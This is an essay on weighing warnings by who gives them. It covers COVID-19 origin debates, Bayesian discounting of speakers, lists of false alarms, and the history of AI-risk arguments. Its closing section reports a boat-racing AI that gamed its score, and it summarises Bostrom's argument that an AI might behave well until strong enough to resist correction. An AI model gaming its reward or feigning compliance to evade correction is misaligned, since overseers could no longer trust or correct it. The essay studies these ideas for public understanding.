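Ackerman and colleagues' survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, is the best available evidence on expert opinion. Its 168 participants, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, worked in 47 countries. On average, they put the probability of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. Four in five thought a natural origin more likely than not, and the median estimate of its probability was 90%.

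The survey has two important weaknesses. Only 15% of the 1,138 people invited completed it, and they may differ from those who did not. It also left out countries that Freedom House rates as "not free", including China, to protect participants from pressure. This made the answers more candid but excluded the scientists closest to the outbreak.

Some critics suspect that virologists favour a natural origin to protect their own research. The survey offers a rough test, because epidemiologists do not usually run virus laboratories. Virologists gave a natural origin an average probability of 82%, compared with 72% among epidemiologists, and Ackerman and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. Professional interest may have moved the answers a little, but epidemiologists also thought a natural origin more likely.

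Good Judgment asked 54 "superforecasters", who had ranked in the top 1–2% for accuracy among more than 100,000 forecasters, how COVID-19 began. After ten weeks of discussion and over 750 comments, they put the probability of a natural origin at 74%, a research accident at 25% and anything else at 1%. Ten of them thought an accident was the most likely explanation. Most roughly agreed on how often viruses jump from animals to people. They disagreed more often about China's secrecy, which some saw as a sign of a cover-up and others as how an authoritarian government would behave in any crisis.

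The forecasters' agreement with the experts is less impressive than it looks. Both groups relied on the same published research, and John Halstead, who commissioned the forecasters' work, also co-authored the expert survey. The forecasters' track record comes from questions that were eventually settled, and this one may never be. Still, few of them had a career in virology to protect, and they arrived at nearly the same figures as the experts.

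Neither group considered the question settled. Only 12% of the surveyed experts thought the origin needed no further research, while 51% saw major gaps.

### Did virologists consider a laboratory accident?

Many virologists reject the charge that their field refused to consider a laboratory accident. They can point to a conference call on 1 February 2020, in which Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, discussed the virus's origin with prominent scientists. Fauci's notes, which Republican senator Rand Paul released in July 2026, record that "there was not total agreement". The virologist Felicia Goodrum, quoted by NPR, called such early doubts "normal scientific questioning" and objected to people treating them as a sign of guilt. Worobey's conduct also supports the virologists' reply, since he publicly asked for both hypotheses to be investigated before he concluded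 that one was much stronger.

The entries NPR quotes do not show that Fauci wrote one thing privately and told the country another, as Paul argues he did. In a later entry, Fauci was "almost certain" that the virus had evolved naturally but kept an open mind about a leak. He added that two possible explanations need not be equally probable.

The history of "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", an influential paper published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020, is better evidence of a gap between public and private views. Its five authors, led by the biologist Kristian Andersen, wrote that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Messages that House Republicans released in 2023 show that the authors had taken the possibility of a laboratory accident very seriously while working on the paper. In April, after publication, Andersen wrote that he was still not fully convinced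 that nobody had grown the virus in a laboratory. He has said that new evidence changed his mind, which explains the doubts of early February better than it explains the April message.

So some virologists did consider a laboratory origin, but expressed more certainty in public than they felt. Their motive is less clear. Scientists who feared that rumours would endanger colleagues or end cooperation with China might have overstated their confidence whatever they thought of Trump.

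### From "debunked" to official truth

In January 2025 the CIA said it considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence, which agencies use when their information is thin or questionable. The Biden administration had ordered the assessment, and Trump's new CIA director released it just after Trump returned to office. The FBI and the Department of Energy already leaned the same way. According to FactCheck.org, the agencies disagreed about which laboratory was responsible, and as many as five other intelligence bodies favoured a natural origin or were undecided.

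The White House nevertheless presented the matter as settled. In April 2025 it redirected two government websites about COVID-19 to its page *Lab Leak* (2025), which calls a laboratory leak the virus's "true origins". FactCheck.org found that each of the page's five numbered arguments was wrong or misleading. When FactCheck.org asked why the administration discounted the published research, a spokesman cited the intelligence agencies and said the media had once dismissed the idea of a leak as a "lunatic fringe conspiracy theory".

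In June 2025, after three years of work, the WHO's scientific advisory group reported that the weight of the available evidence suggested a natural origin, either directly from bats or through another animal. It said that it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a laboratory leak, and that the origin would remain unresolved until it did. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all hypotheses had to remain under consideration.

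In 2026 the American dispute was mostly about Fauci. In June, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released documents about him. She said they showed that he had influenced intelligence agencies' assessments of the virus's origin and later denied it under oath (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reported her accusation as something the documents "reveal", an error much like the *Post*'s in 2020. At a Senate hearing in July, Fauci invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself and declined to answer dozens of questions (Associated Press, *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing*, 2026). Gabbard's accusation, even if true, concerns what officials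 did after the outbreak began.

More records may be released. In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reports that a retired officer who helped review the intelligence is disputing the government's claim that it cannot release more records.

### A bad dismissal of a claim that is probably false

On the best available estimates, the people who dismissed a laboratory origin in February 2020 were probably right. But they could not have known it, because the market studies that support their conclusion came two years later. The *Lancet* letter and the *Post*'s headline would have been just as unjustified if researchers had since found an infected animal. Daszak's failure to disclose an interest and journalists' dislike of Cotton are not evidence for a laboratory origin.

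A hypothesis that is probably false can still matter for policy. The WHO has estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. If there is a 21% chance that a research accident caused the pandemic, the expected number of deaths from such an accident is about 3 million, which is a strong reason to make laboratories safer without waiting for proof. Bloom told NPR that people should keep investigating with an open mind while reducing the risk of both research accidents and natural outbreaks.

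The early dismissal probably did not prevent anyone from finding out where the virus came from. China had closed the market seven weeks before the *Lancet* letter, and it controlled the laboratory's records. Fairer coverage in American newspapers would not have changed either fact, although the letter helped Chinese state media present the question as settled.

The dismissal may have done more harm to science itself. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting nearly $18 billion from the National Institutes of Health. One reason it gave was that intelligence agencies had confirmed a laboratory origin, though it might have sought the cuts anyway. Goodrum told NPR in 2026 that many virologists thought funding cuts and the dispute over the virus's origin were already holding back research on preventing the next pandemic.

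## When is it reasonable to doubt a warning because of who gives it?

Peter Daszak should have told readers of *The Lancet* that he worked with the Wuhan institute, because they would have been right to give his letter less weight. A reader who has some idea of how a speaker behaves can use probability theory to work out how much to discount what the speaker says. Past warnings are a less useful guide, because people who collect them tend to pick the ones that suit their argument.

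### How an outsider can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone with no expertise can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The philosopher listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- whether other experts agree;
- what qualified judges think of the two, including the credentials they have awarded;
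- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman thought that an outsider with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert over a clearly biased one. He cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies prefer to study their most promising drugs, but readers would still want to know who paid for a study.

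A whole field can also share a bias. Goldman's example is researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding, as Fred Singer accused ozone scientists of doing. An outsider can hardly detect this, because the other experts they might consult share it. One partial check is to ask people in a neighbouring field, as the COVID-19 survey did by including epidemiologists as well as virologists.

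Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. An outsider can use them because a question only experts can answer today may be one anybody can answer later. Few people can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone in the city that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must have some expertise. This works badly for catastrophes, which are rare and often lie decades ahead, so most people who warn of one have no record of similar forecasts.

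### Three speakers, one warning

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a hazard is real, then hears a warning about it. Bayes' rule gives the reader's new belief, which depends on how often this speaker would warn if the hazard were real and how often if it were not. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how much the speaker can matter.

It helps to imagine 1,000 possible hazards, of which 100 are real and 900 are not. A disinterested expert who warns about 80% of real hazards and 10% of unreal ones would give 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones. So 80 of the expert's 170 warnings are correct, or 47%. As a formula, with the starting belief of 10% written as 0.1, this is

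(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 = 47%

The same steps give very different answers for a speaker who profits from alarm and for an insider who would lose money or a job by warning:

| Speaker | Warns if hazard is real | Warns if it is not | Correct warnings | False warnings | Chance the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
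| Party that gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Insider who loses by warning | 50% | 2% | 50 | 18 | 74% |

The insider's warning is the most persuasive of the three, even though the insider misses half of the real hazards, because they almost never warn about an unreal one. A warning's weight depends on how many times more likely the source is to give it when the hazard is real than when it isn't. That ratio is 25 for the insider, 8 for the disinterested expert and only 1.5 for the party that gains.

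By contrast, an insider's silence is weaker evidence than silence from a party that gains from alarm. If the insider says nothing, the reader's belief in the hazard falls only from 10% to about 5%, since insiders often keep quiet about real hazards. If the party that gains from alarm says nothing, the reader's belief falls below 3%. A manufacturer's assurance that its product is safe is therefore weak evidence, for much the same reason that its admission of a fault is strong evidence.

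Distrust alone rarely justifies going below the starting 10%. A speaker who warned about everything, real or not, would have a ratio of 1, and the reader should stay at 10%. The reader should go below 10% only if the speaker is more likely to warn when the hazard is not real. This might be true of a foreign agent spreading false rumours, or of a well-funded campaigner who offers only a feeble argument but would surely have found a better one if the hazard were real. Greed and political bias are not usually enough, since a greedy or biased speaker is also willing to warn about real hazards.

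Readers can reasonably become less confident that a hazard is real when they learn that thener warning of it had a hidden interest. A reader who took the speaker for a disinterested expert would have put the probability at 47%, and should lower it to 14% on learning that the speaker stood to gain. That removes most, but not all, of what the warning had added. People who then conclude that the hazard is a hoax are treating the speaker's interests as evidence against it.

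The weakness of this method is that the reader has to supply the numbers. A reader can easily decide that anyone on the other side would warn 60% of the time whether or not the risk is real. Speakers also don't always fit one row of the table. Critics of AI companies, for example, disagree about whether a company gains or loses by warning about AI. The best protection is to choose the numbers before hearing what the speaker says, and to use the same numbers for allies in the same position.

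Agreement between experts can be strong evidence, but only if they reached their views at least partly independently. If a second disinterested expert examined each of the 1,000 hazards separately, both experts would warn about 64 of the real ones and 9 of the others, so a hazard they both warned about would have an 88% chance of being real. If the second expert merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 47%. Goldman showed that this can happen even when the second expert doesn't always follow the first. Someone who goes along with the first expert only 40% of the time still adds nothing if they are just as likely to go along when the first expert is wrong. The 27 signatures on the *Lancet* letter were therefore much weaker evidence than 27 separate investigations would have been, because the letter relied on genome studies by other people.

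### Checking the argument itself

The speaker matters much less to a reader who can check the argument, because the speaker's honesty was a stand-in for the quality of the evidence, which the reader can now judge directly. Suppose an argument this strong would exist for 90% of real hazards and only 1% of unreal ones. A reader who has confirmed that the argument holds up should be 91% confident (90 cases out of 99), whichever of the three speakers supplied it.

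This assumes that the warning rests on that argument alone and that the reader has seen all the relevant evidence. An insider may know things they can't publish. A speaker who gains from alarm may have left out studies that point the other way, so knowing about the interest still gives a careful reader reason to look for them.

Most readers cannot check a technical argument in full, but Goldman suggested that they can still watch how the two sides respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. A reader who knows no chemistry could see that Richard Smalley moved on to a new objection after Eric Drexler replied that no assembler needed "fingers". Goldman warned that a skilled debater can look well informed without being so. A more serious problem is that it can take some expertise to tell a real answer from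 an evasion. A novice who judges a debate this way should probably change their mind only a little.

### The cost of being wrong

A speaker's values can affect a warning even when nobody is biased or dishonest. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas explains how, using the concept of inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

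Her main example is research on dioxins, pollutants that may cause cancer. Toxicologists give them to laboratory animals and compare the cancer rate with that of untreated animals. Since some untreated animals also get cancer, the scientists have to decide how big a difference counts as an effect. With a strict standard, they will seldom judge a harmless chemical to be harmful, but they will miss more of the harmful ones. A looser standard has the opposite effect. Both errors can be reduced at once only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals. Someone therefore has to decide which mistake is worse, and they can't work that out from the data.

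Douglas thinks that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but are never evidence themselves. A toxicologist who hates chemical companies may reasonably want to avoid missing a poison, but that hatred is no reason to think a particular chemical is poisonous.

The traditional reply is that scientists should report how likely a hazard is and leave others to weigh the consequences. Douglas answers that scientists make choices long before they reach a conclusion, such as how to classify an ambiguous result, and the public never hears about most of them. Her view remains controversial. MacGillivray (2019) defends value-neutral risk assessment against the argument from inductive risk. *Inductive Risk*, another philosophical critique, concludes that using values to manage the risk of error would probably make scientific findings less justified.

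A reader can often separate a speaker's estimate of a risk from the speaker's values by asking for a probability instead of a verdict such as "dangerous" or "unproven".

Discounting a source doesn't settle what to do, because the harm from each possible error also matters. Suppose that ignoring a real hazard would do seven times as much harm as taking precautions against an unreal one, and that the precautions would work. The precautions are then worthwhile if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 1 in 8, or 12.5%. A reader who starts at 10% doesn't yet have enough reason to take them. If a warning from the party that gains from alarm raises that estimate to 14%, the precautions become worthwhile, even though the reader distrusts the speaker and still thinks the hazard is probably unreal.

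### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 10% in these examples was arbitrary. Someone judging a real warning would want to know how often such warnings turn out to be right, and people who complain of alarmism usually imply that they rarely do.

Hansen and Tickner examined that complaint in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency's first volume, in 2001, had described hazards that governments ignored for too long. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched for cases themselves, using terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.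 Most came from a handful of books and other works critical of regulation.

To count as a "regulatory false positive", a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national reviews, then on the scientific literature. They sorted the cases as follows:

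| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the US government's response to a maize disease in 1971, its reluctance to approve food irradiation, and its campaign against swine flu in 1976.

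The swine flu campaign is a good test case for doubting a warning because of its source. Twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one died. Experts who met President Gerald Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. Some 40 million people got the vaccine before the government stopped the campaign because of a rare nerve disease, which was several times more common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came. Two members of Congress had suggested that the plan would mean huge profits for vaccine makers, and a campaign group had hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money. These critics turned out to be right to doubt the plan, but their suspicions were not evidence about the virus. British researchers had better grounds for doubt. They gave the virus to six volunteers, only four of whom developed even minor symptoms, and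 concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

Hansen and Tickner's figures don't quite support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced, because the two conditions exclude many warnings that an ordinary person would call false. The alleged link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism is one of the 11 alarms that led to no regulation. Large studies found no link, and the scare lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but the case did not count as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The 32 undecided cases did not count either, though many of them may turn out to be false alarms.

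Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the journal article on which the chapter is based for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated harm. For example, Cox argued that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as known causes. Cox thought this could explain why the search found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

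The review shows that critics of regulation are unreliable judges of false alarms. Even if Cox is right about several cases, the critics' lists included acid rain, global warming, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. But the review cannot show how often warnings are right, because it started from warnings that someone had already called wrong.

### A failed forecast and two heeded warnings

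Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine clearly failed. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known among his colleagues for research on butterflies and plants, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", as quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. Famines killed millions of people that decade, far fewer than he predicted, and the world's death rate kept falling. In the 2010s, famines killed 1.1 million people, according to *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile article published by Genetic Literacy Project after Ehrlich's death in March 2026.

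In Ehrlich's defence, World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* objects that some obituaries ignored the hundreds of millions of people affected by famine and hunger in recent decades. The complaint is fair, but Ehrlich had predicted that hundreds of millions would die within about ten years. Nobody can argue that his warning prevented the famine either, because he had written that no crash programme could.

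The table of speakers would have given a reader in 1968 no reason to doubt Ehrlich's warning of famine, since he was a respected scientist with no obvious financial stake in it. A better clue was that his expertise was in butterflies, not agriculture. Later readers also had his track record, and his refusal to learn from it gave them more reason for doubt. In 2023 he answered critics of a television interview by citing peer review and his scientific honours, writing "If I'm always wrong so is science", according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*. By Goldman's standards, an expert's record on the question at issue should count for more than general honours.

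A person's bad record is a reason to doubt that person, but not everyone who agrees with them. In 1983 Ehrlich led the paper that raised the possibility of human extinction in a nuclear winter. A reader who remembered his failed predictions from 1968 had good reason to discount that suggestion, but no reason to discount other scientists' calculations of the smoke and cooling.

Ehrlich's forecast also shows that false alarms can do serious harm. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that his emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, writes that Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to support forced sterilisation in India. Anyone who argues that it is better to be safe than sorry has to take such harms into account.

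A warning that people heed is harder to judge, because the disaster does not happen whether the warning was right or wrong. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production. The United Nations has estimated that action since 1987 has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts (cited in Collaborative on Health and the Environment, 2013). Nobody can check that estimate by observing what would have happened without the action. But scientists had measured the damage to the ozone before governments acted, so the evidence for the hazard does not depend on the estimate. The ozone layer is nevertheless on the list of 88 alleged false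 alarms.

The year 2000 computer bug is a less clear case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the warning had been a racket, since many of those who gave it were consultants selling the repairs. In the table, these consultants would belong with the party that gains from alarm. But any programmer could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, so nobody had to rely on a consultant to know that the fault existed. People depended more on the consultants to judge the scale of the danger, which is still disputed. Countries that spent much less also had few serious failures, though they may have relied less on computers or benefited from corrected software that other countries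 had paid for.

### Why lists of ignored experts mislead

People who think society ignores too many warnings have their own lists. The best known is in *Warnings* (2017) by Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy. They call experts whom nobody believed "Cassandras", after the prophetess in Greek myth. Their cases include an accountant who saw through Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund and a scientist who warned that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a storm like Hurricane Katrina.

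In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says the idea for the book came from noticing how often investigations after a disaster turn up an expert who saw it coming. This method finds only people who were right. Suppose that 1,000 experts each warn of a different disaster and 20 of the disasters happen. Investigators will find an ignored expert behind each of the 20, but they won't look for the other 980, so they won't see that only 2% of the warnings were correct. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader, made a similar point in a comment below Clarke's article. Gonzalez could start a blog for every major city, each forecasting an economic collapse, and would be right about a few of them.

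Clarke and Eddy also tried to work out which warnings deserve attention. Garber (2017), in *Warnings*, a review of their book, describes their "Cassandra coefficient", a set of 24 factors that an analyst weighs by judgement. Three of the factors are that the predicted event has never happened before, that the decision-makers lack the expertise to understand it, and that the person warning is off-putting. These could plausibly explain why people ignored good warnings, but they may be just as common among bad ones. A trait that is equally common among correct and mistaken experts has a ratio of 1, as does a speaker who warns about everything. To find out whether the factors differ between good and bad warnings, Clarke and Eddy would have needed to score a comparable set of failed warnings. Bayesian Investor, in *Book review* (2018), judged that they had chosen their warnings with above-average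 skill but had not explained how.

The second half of *Warnings* is a fairer test because it names seven possible catastrophes in advance, including pandemics, nuclear winter and dangers from AI. The COVID-19 pandemic began less than three years later, but one success is weak evidence, especially since public health experts had long expected another pandemic at some point.

A base rate for valid warnings requires a list that someone drew up without regard to which warnings would prove right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came close to this. He took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list another researcher published in 1977, and judged them with about 30 years of hindsight. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

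Mazur's results also support giving some warnings less weight because of their source. Warnings were more likely to be true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from government officials or citizens' groups. The amount of hype was unrelated to whether a warning was true. There were exceptions, such as the biologist and writer Rachel Carson, who was not working at a research institution when she warned about the pesticide DDT.

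Mazur's 58% is the best available figure, but with only 31 cases the true rate could easily be anywhere between 40% and 75%. It applies to health scares that were prominent enough to become public controversies, and most of those concerned familiar kinds of harm, such as poisoning and cancer. It also cannot replace the 10% in the worked example, which was a belief about a hazard before anyone had warned of it. Mazur's figure describes hazards that people had already warned about, so starting from 58% and then adding the warning would count the warning twice.

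A list of past warnings about human extinction could never include one that came true, because someone must survive to compile it. Every warning on the list will have been wrong, averted or not yet due, however well founded it was.

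## How were AI risk arguments received before 2023?

Long before machines could plausibly escape human control, scientists were warning that they might. For most of the period before 2023, AI did not divide political parties, and people argued about it mainly in scientific journals and technology magazines. Many critics rejected the warnings on technical grounds, while others dismissed the people who gave them as Luddites or scaremongers.

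### A checkers program and its author

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argued that learning machines could be dangerous even if they did exactly what people told them to do.

A machine that learns can find strategies that its makers did not foresee. Wiener's example was a checkers (draughts) program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Machines also work much faster than people, who may not understand what a machine is doing until it is too late to stop it. People may also give a machine a goal that is not quite the one they want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner realised that production should have stopped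 six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games when to launch nuclear weapons might win on points and destroy the country it was defending. Wiener therefore argued that people had to make certain that a machine's goal was the one they really wanted and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who created the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Samuel argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules.

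This answered part of Wiener's article, which had rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and had suggested that machines might come to dominate people. But the bottle factory could ruin its owner without a will of its own if its goal were badly specified. Wiener expected the trouble to come from exactly the subsidiary intentions that Samuel described.

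Samuel had a better reply, which Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* Samuel argued that people cannot program a machine to do something until they understand how to do it, so human understanding has to grow along with the machines, and human control will grow with it. If so, the gap that worried Wiener could never open. This was a reasonable view of the computers of 1964, but it has turned out to be wrong, because developers now train neural networks that learn from examples, and nobody fully understands how the trained networks work. Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but he guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

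Wiener's point about goals has held up better. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

Readers in 1960 could fairly have given Samuel's reassurance less weight because his employer, IBM, sold computers and had reason to calm its customers. But he also knew the program better than anyone and gave reasons that others could examine. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, a sceptical retelling of the exchange, reports that Wiener's warnings made headlines and concludes that his prophecies did not come true. That verdict is too simple, because Wiener's article set no date for machines to become dangerous.

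Samuel's tone hardened. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". His evidence was that computers had done a great deal of good since Wiener's death. That is weak evidence about machines far more capable than those of 1981, and the remark about paranoia is no evidence. His comments still aren't a clear case of political dismissal, because he had answered Wiener's argument in print two decades earlier.

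### The replies to Bill Joy

The next warning to reach a wide audience was *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the *Wired* essay that also drew attention to "grey goo". Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics shared a danger that nuclear weapons lacked, because their products could copy themselves and a small group could misuse them without rare materials or large facilities. He thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 and that robots able to build improved copies of themselves would soon follow. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous research under a system of inspections. He modelled this on the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons.

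Joy had thought about how a warning's source affects its reception. He was alarmed by a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. It described people becoming so dependent on machines that they could no longer turn them off. Joy called Kaczynski a Luddite but added that "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument". He also showed friends the passage and watched their faces when they discovered who had written it. This came close to testing whether people judge a claim by its source, but Joy did not report their reactions.

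The most substantial early reply to Bill Joy was *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), by John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. Despite the title, they wrote that Joy was no Luddite and that everyone should listen to him. They objected that he had considered technology but left out society. In the 1950s, futurists had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties drastically slowed nuclear power's development. Genetically modified crops were meeting similar resistance in 2000. Brown and Duguid added that nanotechnology existed almost entirely on the drawing board and that robots could not learn "in any significant way".

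The argument about society is good, but it supports taking warnings seriously. Protesters and regulators act because somebody has told them about a danger. Brown and Duguid accepted this, and suggested that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they predicted. They were less fair to Joy in writing that he had given little thought to how people should respond, since he had proposed treaties, inspections and a code of conduct for scientists.

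Other replies focused on the remedy. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, disagreed with him much more about policy than about the hazard. According to Joy's essay, Kurzweil put humanity's chances of survival at only "better than even". But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) considered the technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight to relinquishment.

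Some critics attacked Joy personally. Reason's *Joy, to the World* carries the subtitle "A techno-celebrity's childish manifesto" and mentions his stylish all-black outfits in its third paragraph. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) appeared on a website for enthusiasts of radical technology, who were themselves on the edge of respectable science. It accused him of a "public show of ignorance" because he had not studied earlier work on the subject. This criticism can be fair if the earlier work answers his argument. Otherwise it is boundary work, which dismisses him as an outsider without addressing the argument.

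### *Superintelligence* and the "Luddite" award

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known statement of the argument for existential risk from AI. Bostrom argued that a system could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, and that it might behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. Specialists already knew the argument. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of the objections, cites a reply to critics that Bostrom published in 2003. The book brought the argument to a much larger audience, helped by Elon Musk, who recommended it and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

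Several computer scientists answered Bostrom directly. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote in a 2015 review that the book exaggerated both the power that intelligence brings and the difficulty of teaching ethics to a machine. He suggested that developers could choose admirable people who had died and tell the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Bostrom's defenders could reply that a machine might know exactly what those people would think and still not act on it, but Davis had given a reason to reject a specific step in the argument. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that worrying about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years was a mistake, because recent progress had been in narrow skills.

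In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the most quoted objection, saying that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The joke made the worry sound silly, but Ng was also arguing that the problem was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, later said it was more as if humanity were already planning to move to Mars and nobody had considered what people would breathe there.

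In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, gave its annual "Luddite" award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, singling out Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The award was named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, admitted that neither man was really a Luddite, but complained that talk of doomsday frightened the public and policymakers and so could reduce support for AI research.

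The award fits the definition of political dismissal well. Its name was an insult to the people giving the warning, and Atkinson complained about what would happen if others believed them. Richard Smalley had made much the same complaint when he accused Eric Drexler of frightening schoolchildren. However, the foundation had given the argument a hearing in June 2015, when it held a public debate on superintelligence with Russell among the speakers.

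### One poll, two headlines

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to find out whether leading researchers shared Bostrom's concern. Of the 193 he contacted, 80 (41%) replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought people would achieve it.

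| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Six weeks later, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine under a headline that began "Yes, We Are Worried". The middle two rows together show that 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive at some point.

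Both sums are correct, but neither supports its headline, because Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A researcher could expect it in 2060 and be very worried, or expect it in 2030 and look forward to it. The question also allowed only one answer, so a fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have chosen "more than 25 years", as would one who saw a 1% chance.

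Dafoe and Russell pointed to an earlier survey by Bostrom and a colleague, Vincent Müller, that had asked about danger. It included some of the most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This was better evidence on the question, but only 29 of the 100 researchers in that group had replied. "More than half" could therefore mean as few as 15 people, and those who worried about AI may have been keener to answer. (Later surveys had far larger samples.)

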